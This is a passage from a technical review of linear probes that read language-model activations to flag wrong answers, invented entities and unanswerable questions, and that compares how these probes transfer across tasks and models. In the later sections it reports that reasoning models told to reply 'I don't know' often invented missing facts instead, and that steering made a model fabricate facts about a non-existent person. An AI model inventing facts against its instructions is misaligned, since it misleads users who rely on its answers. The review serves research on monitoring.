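A bundle, though, has no component for a task that was missing from training, so unlike a shared representation, it should fail there. Azizian and colleagues found a drop on each held-out dataset, which fits a bundle better, but the gain that Liu and colleagues found from varied training fits some sharing. These results are compatible if the shared part is real but weak.

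### Why orthogonal weights don't prove separate representations

Two sets of weights can be at right angles and still give nearly the same scores. For example, if two coordinates always have equal values, a probe with weights (1, 0) and a probe with weights (0, 1) score every activation identically, although their cosine similarity is zero.

This weakens another result from Azizian and colleagues. They trained sparse probes, using a penalty that pushes most weights to exactly zero, and found that probes for different tasks used mostly different coordinates, with less than 15% overlap for most pairs. But when several coordinates are correlated, a sparse probe tends to keep one and drop the rest, and small differences in the data can determine which one it keeps, so probes that use different coordinates may still rely on the same information.

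Weights can also differ in places where the activations barely vary. Take the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0, and suppose that the two coordinates are uncorrelated, with variances of 9 and 1. Most of the variation in both scores comes from the first coordinate, which the probes treat alike. The correlation between their scores is

(1 × 9 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1)) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

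Ying and colleagues use this kind of correction, which they call the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. For weights w₁ and w₂, and the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations, it is

w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ · w₂ᵀΣw₂)

The corrected cosine gives little weight to directions along which the activations vary little. It equals the ordinary cosine computed after rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction, called whitening, and adjusting the probes' weights to match. The correction matters because the activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 coordinates but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions in these experiments. The ordinary cosine was close to zero for most pairs of datasets, including definitions and facts about the world, even though the probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on those facts. Across all pairs, the ordinary cosine explained 56% of the variation in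 transfer, and the corrected cosine explained 98%.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If the test task's own probe is nearly perfect, as it was here, another probe whose scores correlate strongly with it must also rank the cases well. The measure explains why the ordinary cosine is misleading, but it can't be used to predict transfer to a task without labels, because it requires a probe trained on that task.

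Limited data can also make two estimates of the same direction point in different directions. Suppose right and wrong answers differ in the same way on two tasks, their averages lie 3 units apart, and each of 4,096 coordinates varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. With 100 right and 100 wrong answers per task, sampling noise adds about 4,096 × (1/100 + 1/100) = 82 to the squared length of each estimated difference, while the true difference contributes 9. The expected cosine between the two estimates is then about 9/91, or 0.10. Each probe would still have an AUROC of about 0.75 on both tasks.

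Real activations vary along far fewer directions, and Azizian and colleagues tuned the penalty on large weights to limit this noise, so noise may explain only a small part of what they found. A builder can measure the noise by training two probes on separate halves of the same dataset. If the cosine between these two probes is also low, a low cosine between tasks is only weak evidence that the tasks use different directions.

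### Harder statements and added instructions

Ying and colleagues compared different kinds of truth at roughly the same difficulty, whereas Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) varied the difficulty in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. They wrote true and false statements about which countries cities are in, and made them harder in steps, from a single city to negations, pairs of cities and counting. One counting statement is that exactly two of Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing and Dortmund are in Germany. They also used equations with one, two or three operations. As with Liu and colleagues, the models only read the statements, so the target is whether a statement is true, not whether the model's own answer is correct.

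In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on single cities transferred well to negations and to pairs of cities joined by "and". It transferred poorly to counting over longer lists. A probe trained on counting over two cities reached 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The model therefore represented something about the truth of the harder statements that the probe trained on easier ones did not detect.

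Probes trained and tested on the same task were almost perfect with lists of two cities but dropped to about 0.8 with three. Longer lists made little further difference. With two cities, "exactly two are in France" only requires checking that both are, so the model doesn't have to count. Poulis and colleagues attribute the drop to counting, though they note that harder statements are also longer.

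Arithmetic followed the same pattern. Probes trained on one operation did well on new one-operation equations, worse on two operations and worse again on three. Probes trained on two operations still stayed below an AUROC of 0.65 on three. But the one-operation probe transferred to the simple statements about cities with an average AUROC of 0.96. As in the experiments by Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, simple arithmetic had more in common with simple facts than its subject would suggest, so sorting tasks by subject alone would not have predicted where the probe worked.

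Whether a probe transfers to another task can depend on the layer. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they ranked almost every false one above every true one. They may have learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together, which they don't in a true negation such as "Paris is not in Australia". By the middle layers, probes trained on the same task worked on negations too. Scores on the training task itself were almost perfect from layer 4 onwards, so the diagonal of the matrix would not have revealed the failure on negations.

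Poulis and colleagues also put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and the word "Answer" after it. This instruction changed the directions a great deal, and for the simple factual tasks the new direction was almost at right angles to the old one at some layers. The angle alone proves little, for the reasons above, but a probe trained without the instruction also lost much of its accuracy on some factual tasks when tested with it.

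Using the instruction in both training and testing improved transfer from arithmetic to simple facts. The one-operation probe rose from 0.96 to 1.0, and the two-operation probe, which had transferred weakly, reached 0.96. Instructions of the same length that did not ask for a judgement, such as a request to read the sentence, did not produce this improvement. Leaving out the word "Answer" gave directions much like those found without any instruction, so the opening question alone wasn't enough to change them.

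No instruction made probes transfer well to the harder counting tasks in any of the four models that Poulis and colleagues tested, which had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The benefits of the instruction were less consistent across models. In the two Gemma models, it mainly helped probes trained on counting transfer to simple facts. Larger models, and models that reason in writing before they judge a statement, could behave differently.

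### Choosing what to train on and what to hold out

The training tasks should cover the kinds of question that the monitor will be used on, at the same difficulty and with the same prompt. If users will ask multi-step questions, adding more trivia is unlikely to help. The results from Liu and colleagues suggest that when labelling is limited, it is better to label more tasks than more examples of each. However, they combined 41 datasets, and someone with three would need more than ten examples from each.

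Pooling tasks creates the same kind of shortcut as pooling answers from several models. Suppose a model gets 90% of trivia questions and 20% of maths problems right, and the data contain equal numbers of both. A probe that only distinguishes the two tasks would have an AUROC of 0.85 on the pooled data. Tasks are also easy to recognise. When Azizian and colleagues plotted the activations from their seven datasets, most of the datasets formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was secondary. Calculating the AUROC within each task removes the shortcut from the test, and if the training data contain equal numbers of right and wrong answers from each task, the probe can't use the task to predict which answers are right.

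The held-out task should differ from the training tasks in the way future questions are most likely to. A second set of trivia questions is an easy test for a probe trained on TriviaQA. If a monitor might face unfamiliar reasoning problems, the builder should hold out all the maths datasets together, so that the probe can't learn from one what it needs for another. If future questions might be harder, the test should use a harder version of a training task, such as one with longer lists or more operations. For an answerability monitor, the test should use questions with a kind of missing information that the training data don't contain.

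Ideally, the builder repeats this with each family of tasks held out in turn. As in nested cross-validation, the builder must not base any choices on the held-out results. The builder will probably revise the probe after seeing the first matrix, so one further task should stay unused until the end.

The deployed probe can then be trained on all the tasks, because joint training reduced performance only slightly in experiments by Ying and colleagues and by Azizian and colleagues. Its scores on those tasks estimate how well it will do on familiar questions, but the held-out scores are a better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar ones.

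The builder should also repeat the tests after any further training of the monitored model. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with the base models they came from. For probes trained on ordinary statements, the AUROC for detecting answers changed to please the user was 0.74 in the base version of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

An average over the held-out tasks can hide poor performance on one of them. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and measured how often the probes accepted wrong answers on a seventh. The average was 34%, but in a fifth of the tests the rate was 69% or more. They then tried conformal prediction, which uses labelled cases to set a threshold that keeps an error rate below a chosen limit, here 30%. The limit is guaranteed only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. The standard method lowered the average to 25%, but the rate was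 still 47% or more in a fifth of the tests. A stricter version designed for multiple tasks reduced these figures to 9% and 23%, but accepted only 24% of the correct answers, compared with 52% for the original probes.

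## Why recalling a fact and working out an answer leave different signals

The trivia direction transferred to simple arithmetic but failed on word problems, so the subject of a question may matter less than how the model reaches its answer. A model asked who directed *Inception* can retrieve the name while it processes the question. For a problem that takes five steps, the model usually has to write some of them out before its activations can contain the answer. A probe at the end of the question should therefore detect more information about the answer for the film question than for the five-step problem.

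Researchers have tested some links in this explanation by changing a model's activations and observing what it does, which gives causal evidence. The evidence for other links comes from probes, which only show correlation, or from inference.

### From a familiar name to an answer or a refusal

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model recognises a name. They asked Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest.

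They then used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a very large set. A feature is active when it appears in the sum. They compared how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups did so for all four kinds of name and were in the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

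The table sets out the steps by which such a feature could lead to an answer or a refusal.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Early layers gather the name's tokens at its last token | Causal: copying in activations from a prompt with a known name shifts the output |
| A feature for familiar or unfamiliar names becomes active there | Correlation with what the model got right |
| The feature changes how much later layers attend to the name | Causal: adding its direction raises or lowers attention |
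| The feature changes whether the model answers or declines | Causal: adding or removing its direction changes the refusal rate |
| The model declines because weaker attention leaves it without the fact | Inference |

For the test of refusals, Ferrando and colleagues took 100 questions about unknown names and added a multiple of a feature's direction d to the activations, from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt:

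new h = h + αd

Adding the unfamiliar-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost every question, including one about a well-known basketball player. Adding the familiar-name direction lowered the refusal rate slightly, and in one case the model made up an answer about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss.

The added vectors were about twice as long as the activations, so this experiment shows only that the direction can produce refusals. Removing the direction better tests whether it normally does. Ferrando and colleagues changed the model's weights so that no layer could write along the unfamiliar-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

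The autoencoders had learned their features from the base model, before any chat training, so that training probably attached refusals to a signal that already existed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a second group, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced a circuit for known and unknown names. According to *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), this work also found that such features affect whether a model attempts an answer.

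A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about it. A familiar-name feature should be active on "Barack Obama" whether the model gives his birthplace as Honolulu or Chicago, so it can't be used to detect the associated errors that Cheang and colleagues described. Ferrando and colleagues therefore also searched for features that differ between right and wrong answers, using only questions that the model had tried to answer. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, the best such feature, measured just before the answer, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information. The researchers didn't test whether this feature affects the model's answers.

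### A signal for one particular fact

Tamoyan and colleagues trained a probe that reads the last token of a prompt such as "The director of the movie Inception is", by which point the model has processed both the name and which fact is requested. They used plain prompts for training, then tested the probe on Gemma 2 2B with altered prompts.

| Change to the prompt | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
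| None | 0.896 | 82.0% |
| Single quotation marks around the name | 0.882 | 80.2% |
| An unrelated sentence first | 0.871 | 79.1% |
| The same request first put as a question | 0.856 | 75.6% |
| Facts about other names first | 0.845 | 75.3% |
| Other facts about the same name first | 0.771 | 65.0% |

The signal persists when the punctuation changes or the prompt includes an irrelevant sentence about a cat. It weakens most when the prompt begins with other facts about the same film. Tamoyan and colleagues suggest that the extra text dilutes the signal. But the extra facts might also help the model recall the director, in which case a label based on the plain prompt would no longer apply. Part of the fall in accuracy probably comes from an offset in the scores, because an AUROC of 0.771 would usually allow about 70% accuracy with a well-placed threshold.

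To find out when the signal appears in training, Tamoyan and colleagues probed saved copies of Pythia 1.4B, an open model, every 5,000 training steps. The probe was no better than the baseline on the untrained model but improved early in training, so they conclude that the signal emerges quickly. The evidence for this timing is weak, because even on the finished model the probe classified only 83.1% of test cases correctly, against a baseline of 80.3% that appears to come from always choosing the more common label.

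The same problem affects their comparison of model sizes. The gain over the baseline rises from 2.8 points for Pythia 1.4B to 12 points for Pythia 12B, but the baseline falls to 67.4%. The AUROCs are almost equal, at 0.842 and 0.846. Only the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, lacks a clear signal (0.551).

All of this evidence is correlational. Tamoyan and colleagues say they don't know which parts of the model produce or use the signal.

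### What a model can't show before it starts

A probe applied at the end of the question, before the model works through a multi-step problem, gives every sampled solution to that problem the same score. At best, it can score each problem by its success rate. If a model solves half of the problems in a set 90% of the time and the other half 50% of the time, the best such probe would have an AUROC of only 0.74.

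Now suppose that on the harder problems the model picks one of two methods in its first line, and that one method always works and the other always fails. A probe that reads the activations after that line could reach an AUROC of 0.95 on these same problems, because the model has already made the choice that decides whether it succeeds.

This limit comes from random sampling. If the model always picks its most probable next token, the question does determine the outcome, but to predict it exactly, the activations would have to reflect a calculation the model hasn't yet done. A layer can only use what earlier layers have produced, and writing a step down lets the model run through all its layers again with that step as input. This design suggests that an early probe will usually find an estimate of difficulty and little else.

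### Reading at each intermediate answer

Reasoning models often reach an answer, write something like "wait", and try again. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used these restarts to divide the reasoning into chunks, each containing one intermediate answer. Another language model graded the answers. A small classifier took the last-layer activation at the end of each chunk as input, and in many cases the selection procedure picked a linear one.

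Probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek R1, reached an AUROC of 0.82 on new problems from GSM8K, 0.84 on the harder problems in MATH, and 0.67 on KnowLogic, a set of logic questions. They transferred better between subjects than the trivia direction did. A probe trained on MATH reached 0.63 on the logic questions, and one trained on logic reached 0.74 on MATH. In both cases, the margin above chance was over 70% of that achieved by the probe trained on the target dataset. Transfer from GSM8K to logic was much worse, at 0.56.

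Zhang and colleagues also read the activations partway through each chunk, before its answer. On MATH, the classifier's accuracy a tenth of the way through a chunk was 14% lower than its peak of 79%. Accuracy rose quickly at the start of the chunk and again near the answer. They take this as evidence that activations predict the correctness of an answer before the model has written it.

The experiment doesn't fully support that reading. The model produced almost seven chunks per problem, so most of the "early" positions came after it had written an answer to the same problem. The probe could be judging that earlier answer, which the model often confirms. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been nearly as accurate as the probe at its peak. The AUROCs are better evidence of a signal, but the main results pool answers from easy and hard problems,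 so the signal may partly reflect how difficult the problem is.

There is some causal evidence that models use a signal of this kind when they check their own work. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on CountDown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, could stop the model from verifying its answers. The researchers found similar components in a general reasoning model. The result concerns checking an attempt the model has already written. CountDown attempts are also unusually easy to check, because the model only has to compare the result with the target.

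### Two solutions to the same problem

Comparing a right and a wrong solution to the same problem rules out the problem's difficulty as an explanation. Jan Kirin made this comparison in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. The main model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. It answered synthetic logic questions that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe read the first 48 tokens of the reasoning, and the test covered only solutions that hadn't yet stated an answer.

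On the first 599 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's token probabilities. Much of that lead could reflect question difficulty, because proof depth (the number of rules the model has to apply) and prompt length alone reached 0.686. Kirin therefore generated 1,164 harder questions and added facts about each question to the baseline.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC on the harder questions |
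|---|---|
| Token probabilities and facts about the question | 0.681 |
| The same, plus activations at the end of the prompt | 0.709 |
| All of these, plus activations from the first 48 tokens | 0.758 |

The end of the prompt added little to the baseline, as expected from the argument about steps not yet taken. The first 48 tokens added 0.049 more (95% interval 0.008 to 0.089). The baseline included which option is correct, information a deployed monitor wouldn't have.

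When Kirin compared two solutions to the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%), so the early reasoning contains information about something besides difficulty. That may be haste, since in most pairs the wrong solution stated its answer before the right one did. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe picked the right solution 76% of the time when the wrong one finished first and 52% of the time otherwise.

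The signal was also visible in the text. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the same 48 tokens picked the right solution in 75% of the 73 pairs. The experiment supports reading the signal after the reasoning has begun, but gives little reason to prefer activations to text. On GSM8K, the probe picked the right solution in 53% of pairs, and a related Ouro model gave 57%. Both intervals included chance.

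Probing much later in the solution barely raised the AUROC. On the first 599 questions, a probe that read everything up to the final answer line reached 0.782, although it covered a somewhat different set of solutions. Many solutions had already stated their conclusion by then, so the late probe could check an answer that the early probe had to predict. If the delay mattered as much as the example with two methods suggests, the late probe should have outperformed the early one by more.

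The repeated passes through the layers add computation while the text stays the same, which allows another test. Kirin trained probes to pick the best of several finished answers. At layer 8, the probes succeeded 40% of the time on the first pass, 56% on the second and 63% on the third, compared with 28% for guessing. Probes trained on shuffled labels also beat guessing, scoring between 33% and 42%, which Kirin couldn't explain, so there was little signal on the first pass. The amount of computation can therefore affect the signal even at a fixed position, at least when the task is to judge finished answers.

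None of this shows that the model uses the signal. Kirin tried seven ways of choosing a direction to add to the activations, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded, though the tests were small. Kirin also cites work by Sun and colleagues (2026) in which activations for right and wrong solutions looked alike in early steps and separated later. Sun and colleagues improved results on long problems by steering the activations, so whether the signal affects the model's success is still an open question.

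### A probe for invented names that also works on mathematics

Obeso and colleagues provide the best evidence that factual and mathematical errors have something in common. They trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. The training data included short trivia answers and long answers in which a stronger language model with web search had labelled these details. Those labels are noisy, since a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%.

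The probes also worked on solutions to MATH problems, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The table compares a linear probe with semantic entropy, which samples ten alternatives and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B: probe / sampling | Llama 3.3 70B: probe / sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 / 0.719 | 0.867 / 0.714 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 / 0.654 | 0.873 / 0.604 |
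| TriviaQA | 0.918 / 0.910 | 0.948 / 0.810 |
| MATH | 0.845 / 0.852 | 0.864 / 0.793 |

The trivia scores probably overstate how well the probe would do in ordinary use, because the test kept only questions that the model got always right or always wrong across five samples. The MATH scores seem to reflect real transfer from facts to mathematics, though for the smaller model the probe did no better than sampling.

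Obeso and colleagues gave each MATH solution the highest score of any token in it, because a solution has no single name or date to judge. Since this score depends on the finished text, their result doesn't conflict with poor forecasts made at the end of the question, before the model writes a solution.

Taking the highest score can also favour long solutions. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a high score by accident, a 200-token solution would contain at least one 18% of the time, and an 800-token solution 55% of the time. Longer solutions also tend to be wrong more often. In one of Kirin's GSM8K tests, length features alone had an AUROC of 0.687. Comparing similar-length solutions to the same problem would show how much of the transfer remains.

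The signal also doesn't seem specific to the model that wrote the text. Obeso and colleagues also trained probes together with small adapters that adjust the model's layers. When these probes were tested on another model's answers, their AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of their AUROC on their own model's answers. A late probe may mostly measure how plausible the text is to a capable reader, which would help explain why it works across subjects.

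### Timing or task type?

The clearest comparison comes from Orgad and colleagues, who read the signal in the same models at several tokens. At the end of the question, the signal was only slightly harder to read on mathematics than on trivia. Reading it at the exact answer instead raised the AUROC by at least 0.20 on mathematics, but by less than 0.10 on trivia. If mathematical errors simply left a weaker signal, the AUROC on mathematics should have stayed below that on trivia.

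Timing also explains why one-step arithmetic resembles recall, since the model can produce the answer without writing anything first. This fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the question, a model's own activations predict whether its answer will be correct better than another model's activations do for facts, but not for mathematics. Another model can estimate a problem's difficulty just as well, but it hasn't stored the same facts.

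But timing can't explain everything. Azizian and colleagues read activations at the end of the reply, after all the steps were complete, and their probes still didn't transfer between factual questions and mathematics. They trained each probe on one dataset, whereas Obeso and colleagues used thousands of long answers on many subjects. Probably, timing limits how much signal is present, and the variety of the training data affects whether one direction can be used to read it across tasks.

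A simple timing explanation doesn't fit the trivia direction's failure on GSM8K either. The models mostly answered without writing out their working, so there were few steps to wait for. A direction trained on GSM8K did find a modest signal, so the trivia direction failed partly because it didn't transfer from trivia to maths problems.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the number of steps within each task type. "Where was the director of *Inception* born?" requires recalling two facts, and a chain of additions can be any length. At several points in each solution, the researcher would stop the model, sample many continuations, and record how often they end in the right answer. If timing is the main cause, a probe's AUROC should depend on how close that success rate is to 0 or 1, regardless of task type. If task type matters separately, AUROC should still differ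 between mathematics and recall when their success rates are the same.

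## Detecting questions that lack the information to answer them

A question such as "A train travels 120 kilometres. What was its average speed?" cannot be answered because the journey time is missing. In principle, a probe can detect this omission at the end of the prompt, since it is already present in the text the model has processed. In a longer problem, the omission may become apparent only when the model reaches the step that needs the missing number.

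Questions can be unanswerable for at least three reasons, which call for different responses.

| Reason | Example | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The question omits something | The train's speed, without the time | The user could supply it |
| The supplied passage omits the fact | A passage says Norman architecture preceded Early Gothic, and the question asks what followed Early Gothic | Another document |
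| Nobody knows | "Did we invent math or discover it?" | Nothing |

In the architecture example, the model may know the answer from its training. The question still counts as unanswerable because the label depends only on whether the passage contains the answer. This labeling suits a system that must answer from supplied documents, but a general assistant could reasonably answer from memory.

### Does one probe detect all three?

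Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, tested this on six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They used two datasets for each reason a question can be unanswerable: SUM and UMWP for maths problems, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue for passages, and SelfAware and KUQ for questions that nobody can answer. Each dataset had about 600 questions, half of them unanswerable. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression at the last prompt token and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. The table gives the range of AUROCs across models.

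| Training and test data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Same dataset (average for each model) | 0.94–0.98 |
| One maths set to the other | 0.77–0.97 |
| One passage set to the other | 0.77–0.90 |
| Between maths and SQuAD 2.0 | 0.38–0.94 |
| Between maths and MuSiQue | 0.17–0.90 |
| SelfAware to SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Probes transferred between datasets in every model when the questions in both were unanswerable for the same reason. Word cues don't explain this, because a classifier that used only word counts, with rare words weighted more heavily, trailed the probes by at least 0.44 on the maths and passage sets. It scored 0.24 on SUM, which consists of pairs of nearly identical problems, one answerable and one not. A test problem's twin in the training data probably misled the classifier, since it had almost the same words but the opposite label.

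Transfer between maths questions and questions about passages ranged from excellent to strongly reversed, even though both kinds lack the information needed to answer them. A builder who needs to detect both kinds should therefore train on examples of each.

### Why a separate representation remains unproven

The near-chance scores from SelfAware to SUM suggest that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing". Kamiński and colleagues tested that interpretation but left the question open.

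The wording of the questions in SelfAware and KUQ is a problem because it can reveal which ones are answerable. Both datasets take their answerable questions from existing factual quizzes, while their unanswerable questions were written separately. A classifier that uses only word counts reaches an AUROC of 0.94 on each dataset. A classifier trained on the words in one dataset also scores 0.89 to 0.91 on the other, so transfer between them could reflect a shared style of question.

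To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each activation from the question's word counts, subtracted the prediction, and trained new probes on the remainder. These probes still scored 0.81 to 0.92 on SelfAware, so vocabulary doesn't fully explain the signal there. Transfer from SelfAware to SUM rose to between 0.77 and 0.80 in three of the six models. In those models, the original probes may have failed on maths because they relied on the questions' style. In both Gemma models, the new SelfAware probes transferred better to maths than SelfAware and KUQ probes did to each other.

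Transfer between datasets also depends on the layer. Kamiński and colleagues used one layer per model, chosen for its average performance within the datasets. With four datasets, transfer between maths and SQuAD 2.0 ranged from 0.66 to 0.94. When they added MuSiQue and KUQ, the chosen layer changed in three models and the lower end of that range fell to 0.38, although the maths and SQuAD questions were the same.

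Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, found a similar dependence on the layer in Gemma 2. A probe trained on SQuAD also recognised equations with an undefined variable, such as one that gives n and u but asks for n × t, though it did considerably worse at layer 20 than at layer 31, where it did well. It did poorly at both layers on questions about a person's age, which required the model to recall whether the name belonged to a celebrity as well as read the prompt.

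The geometric evidence is also inconclusive. Kamiński and colleagues measured the angle between the SelfAware direction and the plane containing the maths and passage directions, and compared it with the angle between the maths and passage directions themselves. The first angle was 5 to 16 degrees larger than the second in all six models. After whitening, it was not clearly larger in any model and was clearly smaller in three. Replacing SQuAD with MuSiQue also reversed the unwhitened result in both Gemma models.

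A dataset that matched answerable and unanswerable questions for style would make the comparison more informative. Until one exists, a builder can use the evidence for transfer within each kind of question without assuming that "nobody knows" has its own direction.

### Choosing a direction by its effect on abstention

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) used causal tests to choose where to read the signal. They worked with Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on four passage datasets. They computed a difference-of-means direction from answerable to unanswerable questions at every layer and at each formatting token between the question and the reply.

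They then added each candidate direction to the model's activations on a separate set of questions. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage lacked the answer, so they measured how much each direction favoured p, the probability of that word's first token:

steering score = average of [log p − log(1 − p)]

They kept the highest-scoring direction, which came from near the middle of the model, and set a threshold along it to classify new questions.

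The table gives Llama's results on SQuAD 2.0 after training on each dataset. RepLiQA's questions are about documents written for the dataset, so a model can't answer them from memory. Natural Questions contains real user queries. Scores are macro-average F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for both classes and has a maximum of 100.

| Trained on | Logistic regression | Direction, original threshold | Direction, threshold reset on SQuAD |
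|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83.6 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| RepLiQA | 63.6 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| Natural Questions | 72.4 | 80.4 | 81.7 |
| MuSiQue | 44.3 | 51.0 | 82.5 |

The last row shows how an offset can look like failed transfer. The MuSiQue direction did little better than guessing on SQuAD with its original threshold, but matched the direction trained on SQuAD when given a new threshold.

Lavi and colleagues conclude that the direction generalises better than logistic regression. But they reset the threshold only for the direction, using labelled questions from the test dataset, so some of the regression's shortfall could also come from an offset in its scores. Kamiński and colleagues' logistic regressions support that explanation, since they transferred between SQuAD and MuSiQue with AUROCs of at least 0.77, though the models and layers were different.

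Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, tested a similar direction on Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it classified 82.5% of questions correctly on the dataset it came from and 80.2% on the others. They also trained a small set of added weights to make the same judgement. With these weights, the model scored 91.2% on the dataset used to train them but only 68.9% on the others, slightly below the 71.3% the unmodified model achieved when asked whether the passage was sufficient.

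Luo and colleagues reset the threshold without labels by using the median score on the new dataset. This worked because exactly half of the questions were unanswerable. If only 10% were, a median threshold would still flag half of all questions, including at least 44% of the answerable ones. Two of their four datasets were versions of MuSiQue, so transfer between those two is an easy test.

Model size may also matter. In a separate test across five datasets, the lowest transfer AUROC was 0.465 for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.766 for the 7-billion-parameter one.

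Lavi and colleagues also tested whether their direction could control abstention. When they added it at the highest strength they used, the models abstained on 97% of unanswerable questions and 95% of answerable ones. Subtracting it reduced these figures to 19% and 2%. The direction therefore affects the decision to abstain, though some effect was expected because they had chosen it for promoting the word "unanswerable". Since adding it made the models abstain on both kinds of question, it may act on the abstention itself rather than on the model's assessment of the passage.

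The passage directions partly carried over to other kinds of unanswerable question. With thresholds reset on the new data, they reached F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware but only 59 to 62 on CREPE, which contains questions based on false assumptions. The SelfAware result is another reason to doubt that missing information and unknowable questions are completely separate, although that dataset's difference in style could have raised the scores.

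Some of the apparent errors came from wrong labels in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 misclassified questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions and judged that 26 were mislabeled. It is therefore worth checking a sample of errors by hand before trying to improve the probe.

### When information arrives over several turns

In a conversation, a question that lacks information at first may become answerable later. Kamiński and colleagues built 423 conversations in which a user reveals a task one piece at a time, and labelled 1,661 turns as sufficient or insufficient. The tasks were solving school maths problems, writing short Python functions and writing sentences from data.

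In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each. The user wants to know how much she raises. The answer is $108, but the model can't work it out until it has all four facts.

Single-question probes mostly failed on these conversations. At the middle and late layers, where they had worked best, their AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of the four models tested. Across all four, the probes classified the information as sufficient too early in 74% to 98% of conversations, typically by one or two turns. AUROC was higher at the first one or two layers, between 0.77 and 0.85, but activations there still largely reflect the individual words.

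One possible reason is that the training examples were fully formed questions with missing information, whereas an early turn may state a fact without asking anything. The model's own replies also affect the activations. Removing these replies from the context raised Granite's best single-question AUROC from 0.79 to 0.83.

Probes trained on the conversations did much better, but so did simple baselines. The right-hand column shows results from comparing only turns at the same position in their conversations, averaged over the second, third and fourth turns.

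| Predictor | All turns | Same turn number |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on conversation turns | 0.93–0.94 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Word counts from the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Turn number divided by total turns | 0.93 | 0.81 |

Later turns are more likely to have enough information to answer the question, so a predictor can score well by detecting how far the conversation has gone. Comparing only turns at the same position in their conversations removes part of that advantage, and the probe then does no better than word counts. A real monitor couldn't use the last predictor because a conversation's final length isn't known in advance, but that predictor's score shows how closely the labels follow the design of the conversations.

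The muffin conversation also shows how the trained probe can fail. In a run with Qwen3.5 9B, its estimated probability of missing information was 0.995 after the user gave the number of trays, 0.79 after the number of muffins per tray and 0.35 after the price, even though the user hadn't yet mentioned the donation. The model answered $144, then corrected this to $108 on the next turn. Kamiński and colleagues also used these probes to decide when a model should ask for clarification, but this didn't reliably improve its final answers.

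### When the model answers anyway

Models don't always abstain when a question has a detectable gap in its information. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models unanswerable problems from SUM and told them not to add assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if information was missing. The models abstained on 17% to 54% of the problems.

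In the other responses, the model either invented the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem, or kept reasoning until it ran out of tokens. One model repeatedly returned to an expression with an undefined operation. At one point it considered that the problem might lack information, but then it tried another interpretation.

Liu and colleagues trained probes on activations from the reasoning and averaged their predictions over the tokens written so far. Accuracy rose as the reasoning progressed and exceeded 80% by the end for most models. By then, a model may have written that something is missing, so a text classifier might be just as accurate. But part of the signal is present earlier, since Kamiński and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM with one of the same models from the end of the prompt alone.

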